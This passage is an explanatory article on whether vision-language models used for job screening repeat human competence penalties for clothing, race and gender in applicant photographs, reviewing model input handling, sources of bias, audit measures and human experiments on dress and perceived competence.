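# Do AI screening models that see candidate photographs repeat human penalties for dress, race and gender?

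## Photographs in candidate screening and what a competence penalty is

Vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text as input and answer in text, answer differently depending on the clothes, race and gender in a job candidate's photograph. It is less certain whether they repeat human penalties, because researchers have tested only parts of the human pattern. The main tests covered models up to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the results may not hold for the newer models now in use.

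A screening model scores, ranks or filters applicants before a person decides whom to interview. The question matters wherever an employer uses such a model and the application shows the applicant's face.

### Where employers see photographs

Customs on including a photograph in a job application differ by country. *Part 1 of the series on the application process in Germany*, from the federal employment agency (Bundesagentur für Arbeit), says that a photograph is not mandatory but that most employers still expect one, at the top of the CV or on the cover sheet. The University of Klagenfurt's *Tips for your application documents* says that most personnel managers in Austria regard a photograph as standard. It lists Denmark, Sweden, Norway, Finland and the Netherlands as countries where photographs are not customary, and advises leaving them out of applications to the UK, Ireland, Australia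 and the USA.

In the United States, the Maryland Commission on Civil Rights also advises employers, in *Pre-Employment Inquiries (General)*, not to ask applicants for a photograph. It gives similar advice about any question whose answer may indicate race, sex, religion or age, because such questions can be used as evidence of intent to discriminate.

A US employer that never asks for a photograph may still see one. Professional networking profiles usually include a photograph. Recorded video interviews show the applicant at length, and some vendors have sold software to analyse them. Freelance marketplaces show photographs alongside bids, and Luo, in *Look the Part?*, calls profile pictures a key component of many such platforms.

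Applicants choose much of what these pictures show. The careers service at Hochschule München advises students in *Application photo* to wear clothing that suits the company and the role, in muted colours and with understated accessories. An applicant's dress is therefore partly a deliberate signal, unlike their race or gender.

### From a CV page to a score

Whether a model receives the photograph on a CV can depend on the file format in which the applicant saved it. Anthropic's *PDF support* explains that when an employer's software sends a PDF to Claude, Anthropic's model, the system turns each page into an image and supplies it with the page's text. OpenAI's *File inputs* describes the same treatment of PDFs for OpenAI's models with vision. From a Word file, however, OpenAI's system extracts only the text and drops any embedded picture.

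Next the system divides the page image into small squares, which for Claude measure 28 by 28 pixels. Anthropic's *Vision* calls each square a visual token, the counterpart of the tokens, or word fragments, that a language model processes in text. An image *w* pixels wide and *h* pixels high takes ⌈*w*/28⌉ × ⌈*h*/28⌉ visual tokens, where the brackets mean rounding up. In Anthropic's example, an A4 page scanned at 130 dots per inch has 1,075 by 1,520 pixels and so needs 39 × 55 = 2,145 tokens. A photograph of 6 by 9 cm, the largest size that Hochschule München allows, would fill roughly 180 of them. Claude models before version 4.7 accept at most 1,568 visual tokens per image, so the system shrinks the page for them, and a collar or headscarf appears in less detail.

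A vision encoder, a neural network trained on pictures, then converts the squares into lists of numbers. In Qwen3-VL, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, a small connecting network merges each 2 × 2 block of these lists into one and gives it the format that the language model uses for words, according to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). *A failure of Imagination* (2026), summarising the design of the earlier Qwen2.5-VL, notes that the image patches enter the language model's context like any other token. The model processes the blazer, the job titles and the employer's instructions in one sequence. An instruction to disregard the photograph adds text to that sequence but does not remove the picture.

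The employer uses a prompt to tell the model what to assess. In *PopResume*, a dataset for auditing résumé screeners, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) prompted a model to act as a strict résumé grader, gave it a job description and a résumé, and asked for a single score from 0 to 100 without explanation. The model generates the digits of the score as it does any other text. The employer's software then ranks the applicants by score or applies a cutoff.

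Other tests use a forced choice, in which the rater must pick one of two candidates. In *Visual Persuasion* (2026), a model sees two pictures of a candidate and must say which one it would hire. A forced choice can expose a preference too slight to change a score, but it also makes the model pick one even if it has no preference. Results also depend on how researchers read the model's answer. In an earlier benchmark of emotion ratings for faces, models had to write out exactly 25 emotions per face, and the researchers concluded that the models did not reliably beat guessing. *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* (2026) attributes part of that failure to the measurement and reports that models moved from below to above expert agreement.

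### Why a model might inherit human judgements, and why it might not

Much of what a VLM learns about people comes from pictures with text attached. Qwen3-VL's training began with about 67 billion tokens of data, including image-caption pairs, and later stages added roughly two trillion tokens of mixed text and images. If web captions tend to describe people in suits with words such as "executive", a model trained to predict text from pictures will learn that association.

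Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, measured this route for gender in a public collection of 400 million captioned web images. For about 2,000 social categories, such as "sailor" or "homeowner", they computed the share of women in the pictures whose captions contained the word. They then measured how strongly CLIP, an image-and-text model trained on the same collection, associated each word with pictures of women or of men. A straight-line fit based on the share of women explained 57% to 71% of the variation in CLIP's associations, depending on the test pictures.

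That is good evidence for gender in one older type of model. The result for race was inconclusive because too few captions joined the relevant words to people who were not white. The collection does contain material for a racial association, since Middle Eastern-looking people appeared with crime-related captions about three times as often as their share of the collection would predict. The team did not test clothes, but one of their machine-written captions shows how a link between dress and status can get into text. It describes a woman in a dark blazer and white collared shirt as the subject of a professional headshot. This matters because developers, including the Qwen Team, now use other models to rewrite web captions, which could dilute the associations in the original captions or add those of the rewriting model.

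Bias can also enter a model through human ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the developer tunes the main model to earn a high reward. The reward model can pick up whatever the raters favour, including their biases. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) found racial and gender bias in reward models of every architecture it tested, which suggests that the bias came from the preference data. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025) traces gender and ethnic biases from human preferences to reward models for images. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) found that leading reward models favoured text that went against stereotypes of race and religion but favoured text that fitted stereotypes of gender and profession. An overall bias score near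 zero could therefore hide opposite biases that cancel out. These studies cover written answers and generated images, so they make this route plausible for hiring scores but don't test it there.

Developers can also train a model to decline to judge a person when the photograph gives too little evidence, which is known as abstention. In *FairLens*, Khazaie, Radwan and Raza (2026) gave eight VLMs multiple-choice questions about faces. The correct answer was "Cannot tell" whenever the face gave too little evidence to answer. Ovis2.5 chose another answer on about 5% of those questions, GPT-5.2 on about 7% and Llama-3.2-Vision on 99%.

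Abstention of this kind may protect applicants less than the better figures suggest. Khazaie and colleagues measured how the models behaved but not why, so the low rates may not come from such training. They also let the models answer "Cannot tell", whereas a prompt like the one in PopResume requires a score. A model that abstains when it can could still let the photograph affect a score it has to give. Anthropic says that Claude refuses to name people in images, but that restriction does not stop it from judging how suitable a person looks.

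### Measuring a penalty

A competence penalty is the drop in rated competence that one feature of a photograph causes when everything else about the candidate is held fixed. Suppose raters score a woman's competence at 5.8 out of 7 when her photograph shows her in a blazer, and at 5.2 when another version of the photograph shows her in a sweatshirt. The penalty for the sweatshirt is 0.6 points. The two pictures are counterfactual photographs, which are versions of one photograph that differ only in the feature being tested.

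People who see both versions may guess the purpose, so an experimenter often shows each rater only one, at random, and compares the means. The difference is the average treatment effect:

ATE = E[*Y*(sweatshirt)] − E[*Y*(blazer)],

where *Y* is the rating and E the average over candidates and raters. If a mixed set of candidates averages 5.8 in blazers and 5.4 in sweatshirts, the effect is −0.4. Averages conceal variation: one candidate who loses 1.0 and another who gains 0.2 also average −0.4. Here models are easier to study than people. An auditor can submit both versions of every application in separate requests and observe the difference for each candidate, repeating the requests if the answers vary from run to run.

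An interaction is a difference between two effects. If a sweatshirt lowers women's ratings by 0.6 points and men's by 0.2, the interaction is 0.4. With ratings spread evenly over the four combinations of dress and gender, the standard error of the interaction is twice that of the average effect, so finding an interaction as large as the average effect takes about four times as many ratings. A small experiment that reports no gender difference in a dress penalty therefore often provides little evidence about whether one exists.

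Unlike a change of clothes, race and gender are correlated with education and experience in real applicant pools. Yu and colleagues therefore separate the total effect of a protected attribute, such as gender, from its direct effect, the part that does not come from differences in résumé contents. If men score 2 points higher than women overall, but would score only 0.5 points higher if their résumés had the contents of the women's, the direct effect is 0.5 points and the other 1.5 come from differences in the résumés.

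Employers and courts usually look at decisions instead of scores. The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants who make the shortlist. If 50 of 100 men and 30 of 80 women make it, the rates are 50% and 37.5%. The four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, flags a group whose rate falls below 80% of the highest group's rate. In this example, the women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the rule flags it. Yu and colleagues place the rule at the start of a legal inquiry, where it helps to show that a disparity exists. The inquiry turns later to whether job-related criteria justify the disparity.

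For the same model and the same photograph penalty, the ratio depends heavily on where the employer sets the cutoff. If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the photograph effect lowers one group's scores by 2 points, a cutoff that admits half of the favoured group admits 42% of the other. That ratio is 84%, which passes. If the employer raises the cutoff so that only the top 10% of the favoured group get through, 6.9% of the other group do, a ratio of 69%, which fails.

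### Ratings, callbacks and hires

Studies of photographs measure different outcomes, and a result for one does not carry over to the others. A competence rating is an opinion on a scale, usually from someone who is not hiring. A callback is an employer's positive response to an application, typically an invitation to interview. A hire comes later, after interviews, references and competition from other candidates. If an employer invites everyone rated above 5, a candidate whose rating falls from 6.8 to 6.2 still gets a callback, but a much smaller drop can put a candidate just above 5 below the cutoff.

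Data on actual hires are scarcer, but freelance platforms provide some. Luo analysed 63,014 completed jobs on Freelancer.com, which had drawn about two million applications, and found that clients more often hired freelancers who "look the part", even after accounting for demographics and beauty. The sample is large and the stakes were real, but nobody assigned the profile pictures at random, so other differences between freelancers may account for some of the gap. For AI systems, a score from 0 to 100 is closest to a competence rating, a place on the shortlist is closest to a callback, and an answer to "which one would you hire?" is a forced choice between pictures rather than a hire.

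### What it would mean to reproduce the human pattern

In the weakest sense, a model "reproduces" a human penalty if its effect has the same direction, as when people and the model both rate a candidate lower for wearing a sweatshirt. Agreement in size is a stricter test and requires a common unit, since a point on a 7-point scale is not equivalent to a point on a 100-point scale. Researchers often divide each effect by the standard deviation of the ratings, but this can mislead with models. If a model scores nearly every résumé between 84 and 86, the standard deviation is tiny and a half-point shift looks enormous. Researchers should therefore also report the raw shift and its effect on the shortlist.

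The most demanding sense is agreement in pattern, across groups of candidates and across jobs. In the example above, the human penalties are 0.6 for women and 0.2 for men. A model that penalises everyone by 0.4 on the same scale matches people in direction and, with equal numbers of women and men, in average size, but it does not reproduce the gender difference. Similarly, if people penalise a sweatshirt in applicants for a bank but not in applicants for a design studio, a model that penalises it equally in both does not match the human pattern, and an audit that covered only the bank would miss the mismatch.

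## Richer-looking and poorer-looking clothes: nine experiments on human raters

People rate the same man as more competent when his clothes look more expensive. The psychologists DongWon Oh, Eldar Shafir and Alexander Todorov found this in all nine experiments they published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2020. In the eight experiments that used ratings, poorer-looking clothes lowered a man's competence rating by 0.44 to 1.84 points on a scale from 1 to 9. Telling participants to ignore the clothes did not remove this penalty, though it may have reduced it.

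### How the team made the pictures

Oh and colleagues started with photographs of 25 Black men and 25 white men from the Chicago Face Database, a standard set of faces for research. They paired each face with upper-body clothes from modern retailers' websites and, in a second version, with clothes from online vintage shops. Thirty-one judges rated how rich or poor each person looked, and the team kept the 18 Black and 18 white faces whose two versions differed most in these ratings.

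The difference in apparent wealth was mild. Another 15 judges saw the clothes without a face and described each item in three words. Princeton University's *In a Split Second, Clothes Make the Man More Competent* (2019) reports that "rich", "poor" and their synonyms came up only once in 4,725 words. These tests were manipulation checks, which are separate tests of whether people see an altered feature as the experimenter intended.

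Which clothes look poor depends on who is judging. In an interview with Blanding (2020), in *Psychology and Public Affairs*, Shafir said that Hawaiian shirts made men look poorer to these judges, but that this might not be true in Honolulu. The penalties are probably larger than two shirts picked at random would produce, because the team kept the pairs with the widest gap in apparent wealth.

In the first six studies, each participant saw all 36 faces once, half in richer-looking clothes and half in poorer-looking ones. Other participants saw the same faces with the clothes swapped. In study 1, each face stayed on the screen for 129, 553 or 1,059 milliseconds, and the participant then rated the man's competence. The experimenters encouraged participants to go with their gut feeling and did not mention clothes.

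### The nine results

The last column gives the average rating in richer-looking clothes minus the average in poorer-looking clothes, with a 95% confidence interval.

| Study | Participants | What the team changed | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 students and local residents | Original design | 1.84 (1.39 to 2.29) |
| 2 | 52 visitors to a shopping mall | Older participants | 1.16 (0.89 to 1.43) |
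| 3a | 36 students and local residents | Instruction to ignore the clothes | 0.95 (0.70 to 1.21) |
| 3b | 36 students and local residents | As 3a, with a scrambled image after each face | 1.12 (0.87 to 1.37) |
| 3c | 51 visitors to a shopping mall | As 3b, with older participants | 0.77 (0.55 to 0.98) |
| 4 | 36 students and local residents | Same stated job and income for every man | 1.78 (1.38 to 2.19) |
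| 5 | 36 students and local residents | No suits or ties | 0.76 (0.51 to 1.02) |
| 6 | 200 people online | No suits or ties; instruction to ignore the clothes | 0.44 (0.37 to 0.51) |
| 7 | 50 people online | Eight faces crossed at random with ten outfits; same instruction | 0.78 (0.52 to 1.05) |
| 8 | 63 people online | As 7, with a $100 prize for accuracy and no time limit | 0.78 (0.46 to 1.09), converted from a 100-point scale |
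| 9 | 64 students and local residents | Choice between two faces | Richer-looking clothes chosen 69% of the time (66% to 72%) |

Students at Princeton might be unusually alert to signs of money, so study 2 repeated the test at a New Jersey mall with participants whose average age was 39. The penalty was smaller but still more than a point. It also appeared at the shortest exposure, 129 milliseconds, so people probably didn't need to reason their way to it.

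Study 4 tested a more reasonable explanation, that a rater might infer from a cheap shirt that a man has had a poor career and is therefore less able. The experimenters told participants that all the men worked in sales at a mid-size firm and earned around $80,000 a year. The penalty was almost the same as in study 1. Assumptions about the men's jobs or pay therefore don't explain the result, though a rater could still think that a man on that salary who dresses cheaply has bad judgement.

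Suits and ties seem to account for a good part of the penalty in the early studies. Study 5, which used only ordinary shirts and tops, found a difference of 0.76 points, less than half of what studies 1 and 4 had found with similar participants. This matters for job applications because many applicants wear a suit in the photograph, and a test that compares a suit with a T-shirt measures formality as well as apparent wealth.

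Study 6 combined several of these precautions in a much larger sample. The team recruited 405 people online and excluded 202 whose computers had shown a picture for the wrong length of time, along with three who gave every face the same rating. Including these participants led to the same result. The penalty was 0.44 points, the smallest in the series and the most precisely estimated.

### Why random crossing matters most

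In Studies 1 to 6, each face appeared in only one richer-looking outfit and one poorer-looking outfit. Because the face was the same in both versions, it could not explain the difference by itself, but the particular pairing of face and outfit could. A certain jacket might happen to suit a certain man, or a sweater might sit awkwardly under his chin in the edited picture. The judges had rated whole pictures, so the selection could have favoured such accidents. Testing 200 people on the same pictures improves the estimate for those pictures but does not show whether the result holds for others.

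For study 7, the team randomly chose eight of the faces, four Black and four white, and combined each with all ten outfits, five richer-looking and five poorer-looking, to make 80 pictures. Participants saw each face in a randomly assigned outfit. If one outfit happened to suit one face especially well, that could now affect only one picture in 80. The penalty of 0.78 points is therefore due to the clothes rather than to particular pairings.

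It may still overstate the gap between typical richer-looking and poorer-looking tops, because the team chose the ten outfits that had received the highest and lowest competence ratings in study 5 among those without a jacket, tie or dress shirt. Ten outfits are also a small sample of what people wear. Hester and Hehman (2023), in *Dress is a Fundamental Component of Person Perception*, point out that the same pair of jeans can give very different impressions depending on the rest of the outfit, the wearer, the place and the season. They add that an experiment covering all of these would quickly become unmanageable.

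### Can people ignore the clothes?

In study 3 the experimenters asked participants to focus on the person and ignore other features such as the clothes. The penalty persisted, and Oh and colleagues conclude that none of their countermeasures worked. None removed the penalty, but this instruction may have reduced it by a third to a half. Studies 1 and 4, which used the original clothes and similar participants without the instruction, found penalties of 1.84 and 1.78 points, compared with 0.95 and 1.12 in studies 3a and 3b. At the mall the penalty was 1.16 points without the instruction and 0.77 with it. However, these comparisons are between separate studies, and the experimenters did not randomly assign participants to receive the instruction.

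Study 8 offered $100 to the participant whose ratings came closest to those of people who had seen the faces without the clothes. The penalty was the same as in study 7, which used the same pictures. Participants were also poor at the task, with a median correlation of only 0.20 between their ratings and the clothes-free ratings. Because 63 people competed for one prize, the incentive averaged only about $1.60 each, and an employer with a real vacancy has more at stake.

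Study 9 is the only one that randomly assigned participants to receive a warning. Half of them first read that clothes affect judgements of competence and that there is no evidence that clothes reflect actual competence. All participants saw two men whom earlier raters had judged similarly competent, one in richer-looking clothes and one in poorer-looking clothes, and had to say who looked more competent. They chose the man in richer-looking clothes 69% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had no preference. The warning made no significant difference, though with 32 people in each group, the study would probably not have detected a fall of five percentage points.

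Telling human reviewers to disregard an applicant's clothes is therefore a weak safeguard. According to Princeton University's account, Shafir advises them to avoid seeing the clothes where possible and to evaluate people on paper.

### The men in the pictures

All the faces were male. According to Princeton University, the researchers explained that people judge men's and women's competence in systematically different ways, which the study was not designed to examine. The nine experiments therefore cannot show whether poorer-looking clothes lower competence ratings more for women or for men, and they do not cover sexualised dress.

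The results on race are less clear than Blanding's summary, which describes the judgements as remarkably consistent regardless of race. Oh and colleagues found effects of face race that they had not predicted, and describe them as smaller and less consistent than the effect of clothes. An overall effect of race would mean that participants rated one group higher whatever the men wore. It would not show whether poorer-looking clothes lowered ratings of Black men more than ratings of white men, which would be an interaction between race and clothes.

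Study 6 provides the best evidence on that question. The team chose its sample size to detect even a very small interaction between clothes and viewing time, and reports finding no interactions. This suggests the penalty was about the same for Black and white men in these pictures. But the team picked both sets of faces for how strongly the clothes changed the man's apparent wealth. If the same shirt looks poorer on a Black man than on a white man, that selection could have hidden part of the difference.

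### From a glance to a hiring decision

Participants in these experiments saw no résumés and made no hiring decisions. They saw a face and some clothes, in most of the studies for about a second or less. Study 4 added a job and a salary, but these were the same for every man, so only the picture distinguished one from another. A résumé might shrink the penalty by giving reviewers other ways to tell applicants apart. The participants were also not recruiters, who may have more practice at discounting a photograph or firmer ideas about proper dress.

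The human experiments also don't provide a single figure to compare an AI model against. Blanding gives the average effect as two points on a ten-point scale, but only studies 1 and 4 came close to that. The share of variation in ratings associated with the clothes (generalized eta squared) ranged from 37% in study 1 to 3% in study 6. Anyone testing a model should name the human experiment used for comparison and copy its clothes and instructions.

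*Status Stereotype Shapes Clothing-Based Competence Perceptions* repeated the comparison with 98 people in Singapore and 208 in the United States, and asked how competent they thought rich and poor people were. Raters with stronger stereotypes favoured expensive-looking clothes more. In Singapore this depended on believing that rich people are competent, and in the United States on believing that poor people are incompetent. This supports the explanation that people infer wealth from clothes, and then infer competence from that wealth.

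It is less clear that the penalty is specific to competence. Oh and colleagues found similar but weaker effects for other traits, including trustworthiness. *Distrust as a form of inequality* reports on another set of men's outfits, chosen to differ in status. Raters gave the high-status outfits an average of 5.22 for trustworthiness and the low-status ones 4.04. A man in a better shirt may make a better impression overall, which would look like a competence effect in a study that measured only competence.

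One reader of Blanding's article, Rob Slocum, objected that employers should not ignore clothes. He wrote that how someone dresses for an interview is "a huge data point", because it shows whether the candidate understands first impressions. The experiments do not refute this, since the researchers, not the men in the photographs, chose the clothes. But Slocum's argument is about knowing what suits the occasion, so it is strongest for the suits and ties that the team removed in study 5. It is much weaker for the difference between two casual tops, which may reflect little more than what each applicant could afford.

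### Formal clothes on Black men

In 2020 Gurung, Stoa and colleagues tested how clothes affect impressions, using photographs of Black men only. They showed 143 participants photographs of four men, with each participant seeing one kind of outfit: formal clothes, clothes showing that the men had won an event, or sweatshirts and sweatpants. Oregon State University's *Study finds clothing-based racist stereotypes persist against Black men* (2020) adds that the men were student athletes, that the winners' clothes came from a soccer championship, and that the participants were students at a Midwestern university.

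Participants rated the men in formal clothes as more intelligent, trustworthy and warm than the men in championship clothes. They also rated the men in formal clothes above those in sweatpants on several traits, including intelligence and hard work. The researchers had expected championship clothes to do best, because those clothes are direct evidence of success. How championship clothes compared with sweatpants is less certain than the advantage of formal clothes, because accounts conflict. Gurung and colleagues report that championship clothes did better than sweatpants on several traits, while Ellwood (2020), in *Negative stereotypes toward Black men can be provoked or deflected by clothing*, reports that they generally did worse.

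Participants who scored higher on a scale of symbolic racism, with questions such as whether minority groups have received less than they deserve, also rated the men lower on good traits and higher on bad ones. Gurung told Oregon State University that some people are so racist that clothing makes no difference to them. The main analysis adjusted for racism scores, but testing that claim would require comparing the effect of formal clothes on ratings by people with high and low scores.

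Because the experiment included no white men, it cannot show that formal clothes narrow a racial gap. Formal clothes might raise white men's ratings just as much, in which case a button-down shirt would improve a Black applicant's rating without narrowing the gap between him and a white applicant who also wore one.

### When clothes change the race people see

Freeman, Penner and colleagues (2011), in *Looking the Part*, found that clothes can affect which race viewers see in a face. Experiments that vary dress and race together usually assume that dress has no such effect. The researchers made 16 faces on a computer and turned each into a series of 13 steps from white to Black. They then added either business clothes or a janitor's outfit and asked 34 students to classify each face as white or Black as quickly and accurately as they could.

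Students were more likely to answer "Black" when the face came with the janitor's outfit and "white" when it came with business clothes. The effect was strongest for the faces in the middle of the series, where race was most ambiguous, but even there it was small. Students classified these faces as Black 60% to 70% of the time overall, and at that rate the coefficient Freeman and colleagues report implies a difference of roughly four percentage points between the two outfits.

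A second experiment tracked how 21 students moved the computer mouse towards one of the two answers. The outfit again shifted their answers. Even when a student answered "white" for a face above a janitor's outfit, the mouse's path bent slightly further towards "Black" than it did with business clothes. The students seem to have briefly considered the other answer, especially for ambiguous faces.

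Freeman and colleagues explain this with a simple network model of how people categorise each other. In the model, janitor's clothes activate the category "janitor", which activates a stereotype of low status. That stereotype is also linked to the category "Black", so it adds support for that answer while the model is still processing the face. A clearly white or clearly Black face determines the answer, but the stereotype can influence the answer when the face is ambiguous. The simulated answers matched the students' almost exactly. This match shows that the explanation is possible but doesn't prove it, because the researchers set the strengths of the links themselves, partly by intuition. They also note that something other than status, such as stereotypes about intelligence or pay, could connect the clothes to race.

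In a hiring study, part of a dress penalty can therefore arise because clothing changes the race that raters perceive. Suppose raters score a man 0.4 points lower when they see him as Black, and a cheap outfit raises the share who see him that way from 63% to 67%. The outfit lowers his average rating by 0.04 × 0.4 = 0.016 points through perceived race alone. That is far smaller than even the 0.44 points in study 6, and it should be smaller still for the faces that Oh and colleagues used, which people consistently saw as Black or as white.

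The problem is worse if researchers sort candidates by the race that raters report seeing, because the clothes then affect who is placed in each group, and a comparison between groups mixes the effects of race and dress. It is safer to record each person's race independently of the outfit and ask a separate set of raters what race they see in each version. Tests of AI models need the same check, because a model may also classify a face differently when the clothes change.

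Race can also affect how people interpret clothes. Hester and Hehman describe an observer with negative stereotypes of Black people who, on an empty street at night, finds a Black man in a hoodie more threatening than a white man in the same hoodie, or than the same Black man in a suit. In a restaurant at midday, the observer might find neither outfit threatening. The example is hypothetical, but if it is right, a rater may interpret identical clothes differently on candidates of different races.

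## Sexualised and professional dress: an experiment with newscasters

The nine experiments on richer-looking clothes covered only men. *The Perception of Competence in the Newsroom* (McDonagh and Saha, 2022) compared sexualised with professional dress for a woman and a man reading the news. On a scale from 0 to 10, viewers rated the woman 0.8 points less competent when she wore sexualised dress. The man's rating fell by 0.46 points, a drop that could be due to chance. McDonagh and Saha conclude that dress seems to matter more for women, but their data are too imprecise to establish this.

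### Six videos and three surveys

In May 2017 an actress and an actor each recorded the same one-minute news report once in professional dress, once in sexualised dress and once in a red cycling uniform. McDonagh and Saha chose two people of similar age, ethnicity, height, build and acting experience. A media expert directed them to keep their intonation and gestures as similar as possible across all six videos, and an editor added banners and a backdrop so that the clips looked like real television.

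The woman's sexualised outfit was a red dress. McDonagh and Saha concede that it may seem exaggerated, but say they had seen similar ones on networks such as Fox. Their definition of the style also includes long hair and heavy make-up, so the penalty is for the whole look, not only the dress.

Volunteers in the United States each watched one video in an online survey. In August 2017, 465 people were randomly assigned to see the woman in either professional or sexualised dress. In September, 367 people saw the man in one of his two versions. In February 2018, 653 people saw either the woman or the man in the cycling uniform. The main comparison used the first two groups, which made up 832 of the 1,485 participants. After the video, participants rated the newscaster's competence with a slider and answered five questions about the news report.

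Participants knew that the study was about dress style, although the researchers avoided the word "competence" when introducing it. This gave them a hint that someone reviewing job applications does not get. Some viewers may have marked the red dress down because they thought that was the point of the study, while others may have tried to be fair.

### The drop in each newscaster's rating

| Newscaster | Professional dress | Sexualised dress | Penalty (95% confidence interval) | *p* |
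|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 6.397 | 5.595 | 0.802 (0.283 to 1.322) | .0026 |
| Man | 5.841 | 5.382 | 0.459 (−0.206 to 1.124) | .175 |

The *p*-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if dress had no effect. For the woman, chance is an unlikely explanation. Her penalty is about a third of a standard deviation, so the two groups' ratings still overlap a lot. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random viewer of the professional version would rate her higher than a random viewer of the sexualised version would about 59% of the time.

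These viewers had much more information than people who see a face for a second. They heard the woman speak for a minute, with the same script and nearly the same delivery whatever she wore, and her clothes still affected how competent she seemed. But they were not choosing anyone for a job, and viewers may expect appearance to matter more for a newscaster than for an accountant. A CV photograph also shows less than the video did, usually the neckline, hair and make-up but not the rest of the outfit.

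All 465 people in the August survey judged the same actress, so the result may not hold for other women. McDonagh and Saha used only one performer of each gender, whereas Oh and colleagues, in their seventh study, showed each of several faces in several outfits. The two performers were of similar ethnicity, so the experiment also cannot show whether the penalty varies with race.

McDonagh and Saha argue that the penalty arises partly because sexualised dress draws viewers' attention away from a woman's work and towards her body. Viewers' answers to the five questions about the news report don't support this explanation. They got 1.8 right on average, and the newscaster's dress made no detectable difference. But with only five questions, and most answers wrong, this was a crude test of attention.

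### Comparing the dress with a cycling uniform

The cycling uniform helps to separate the ways in which a tight red dress differs from professional clothes. Like the dress, it was red and tight, and on the woman it showed about as much skin. Her rating was 0.627 points lower in the dress than in the uniform (*p* = .016). That gap is more than three-quarters of the original penalty, which suggests that colour, fit and bare skin do not account for most of the penalty.

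Wearing an outfit unsuitable for the job does not seem to be enough to bring a penalty either. Newscasters rarely wear cycling gear on air, yet the published differences imply a rating of about 6.2 for the woman in the cycling uniform, close to the 6.4 she received in professional dress. The comparison has a weakness, because volunteers were not randomly assigned to the two surveys, and those who saw the uniform took part six months after those who saw the professional dress. Those who saw the uniform may also have rated the woman higher because she looked athletic.

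To check that the woman's red dress came across as sexualised, McDonagh and Saha asked 899 other people how sexually attractive they found her outfit in a still picture. The dress scored 1.954 points higher than the cycling uniform on a scale from 0 to 10 (*p* < .001). McDonagh and Saha report no such check for her professional outfit or for any of the man's outfits, so it is unclear whether viewers saw his "sexualised" outfit as sexualised.

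### Is the penalty larger for women?

The woman's penalty is statistically significant and the man's is not, but that does not show that the two differ. Testing for a difference requires the standard error of each penalty, which can be recovered from the published intervals. A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, so:

- Woman: (1.322 − 0.283) / (2 × 1.96) = 0.265
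- Man: (1.124 + 0.206) / (2 × 1.96) = 0.339

The penalty for sexualised dress was 0.802 − 0.459 = 0.343 points larger for the woman than for the man. Different people rated the woman and the man, so the standard error of this gap is √(0.265² + 0.339²) = 0.430, which gives *z* = 0.343 / 0.430 ≈ 0.80 and *p* ≈ .43. The 95% interval for the gap runs from −0.50 to 1.19, so sexualised dress could have lowered the woman's rating by over a point more than the man's, or by half a point less.

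*It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) illustrates the general problem with similar numbers. Two identical experiments could easily produce *p*-values of .005 and .2, which look very different but correspond to estimates 2.8 and 1.3 standard errors from zero.

The surveys were too small to settle the question. Even if the man's rating had not fallen at all, the gap would have been 0.802 points, or 1.87 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for significance. This design would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap only if the true gap were about 1.2 points, which is larger than the woman's entire penalty.

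The comparison between the woman and the man has two weaknesses that more participants would not have fixed. They appeared in separate surveys a month apart, so the two groups of volunteers may have differed. The outfits also may not have been equally sexualised. McDonagh and Saha say that the two sexualised styles cannot be directly compared, and that it is very hard to find equivalent "sexy" looks for men and women without also suggesting something about sexual orientation.

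The cycling uniform gives the fairest comparison between the two newscasters, because they wore the same outfit and each participant in that survey saw one of them at random. The woman's rating was slightly higher, but the difference was not significant, so viewers probably did not think the actress less able than the actor. The result does not show whether a sexualised outfit lowers her rating more than his, because that depends on how far each rating falls from its own starting point.

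In *Class and objectification*, women rated pictures of women and men. Sexualised people received lower competence ratings than others (4.45 against 4.71), and the researchers found no other significant effects on competence. These results show no sign of a penalty confined to women, but a study with roughly 80 participants could easily have missed one. On the evidence from the newscasters, an AI model would be consistent with human judgement whether it penalised women and men equally or penalised only women.

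### Which viewers penalised the woman

McDonagh and Saha expected Republicans to penalise the woman's sexualised dress more than Democrats would, but the estimated penalty was larger among Democrats. Democrats rated her 7.41 in professional dress and 5.8 in sexualised dress, a penalty of 1.61 points (*p* < .001). Republicans rated her 5.441 in professional dress and 4.902 in sexualised dress, a penalty of 0.539 points (*p* = .329).

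McDonagh and Saha did test this difference, and it was not significant (*p* = .14). The calculation used above for gender gives the same *p*-value for party, which is some reassurance that the method works. McDonagh and Saha suggest that Democrats may want professional women to dress as professional men do, or that Republicans may be more comfortable with a conventionally feminine look, but the difference may be due to chance. The evidence is much clearer that Republicans rated her lower overall than Democrats did (*p* < .001).

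The only real sign in these data of a larger penalty for the woman also comes from the Democrats. They rated the man 0.108 points higher in sexualised dress, so the gap between the two penalties was 1.72 points, and the same calculation gives a *p*-value of about .02. This is weak evidence, because it comes from 267 people divided among four videos and is one of several subgroup comparisons, any of which might show a large gap by chance. Among Republicans, the man's penalty was larger than the woman's (0.857 points against 0.539).

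Female viewers penalised the woman by 1.170 points (*p* = .005), while male viewers showed no significant penalty. McDonagh and Saha did not plan this comparison. If about half the viewers were men, the overall penalty of 0.802 points implies that men penalised her by around 0.4 points. Men may have reacted less strongly than women, but the result does not show that they ignored her clothes.

### How the job changes the penalty

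McDonagh and Saha expected the newscaster to lose out because earlier work had found that sexualised dress harms women in high-status jobs. The psychologist Peter Glick and three colleagues published the best-known experiment in 2005. *Dressing Sexy Hurts Women In High- But Not Low-Status Jobs* (Lehmiller, 2013) reports that college students watched a short video of a woman talking about her background and hobbies. The researchers described her as a manager or a receptionist. She wore either a tight skirt, high heels and a top that showed some cleavage, or black trousers, a turtleneck and flat shoes.

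The students rated the manager as less competent and less intelligent in the sexualised outfit, but the outfit did not affect their ratings of the receptionist. Live Science's *Study* reports that they also guessed the woman's college grades and the quality of her college.

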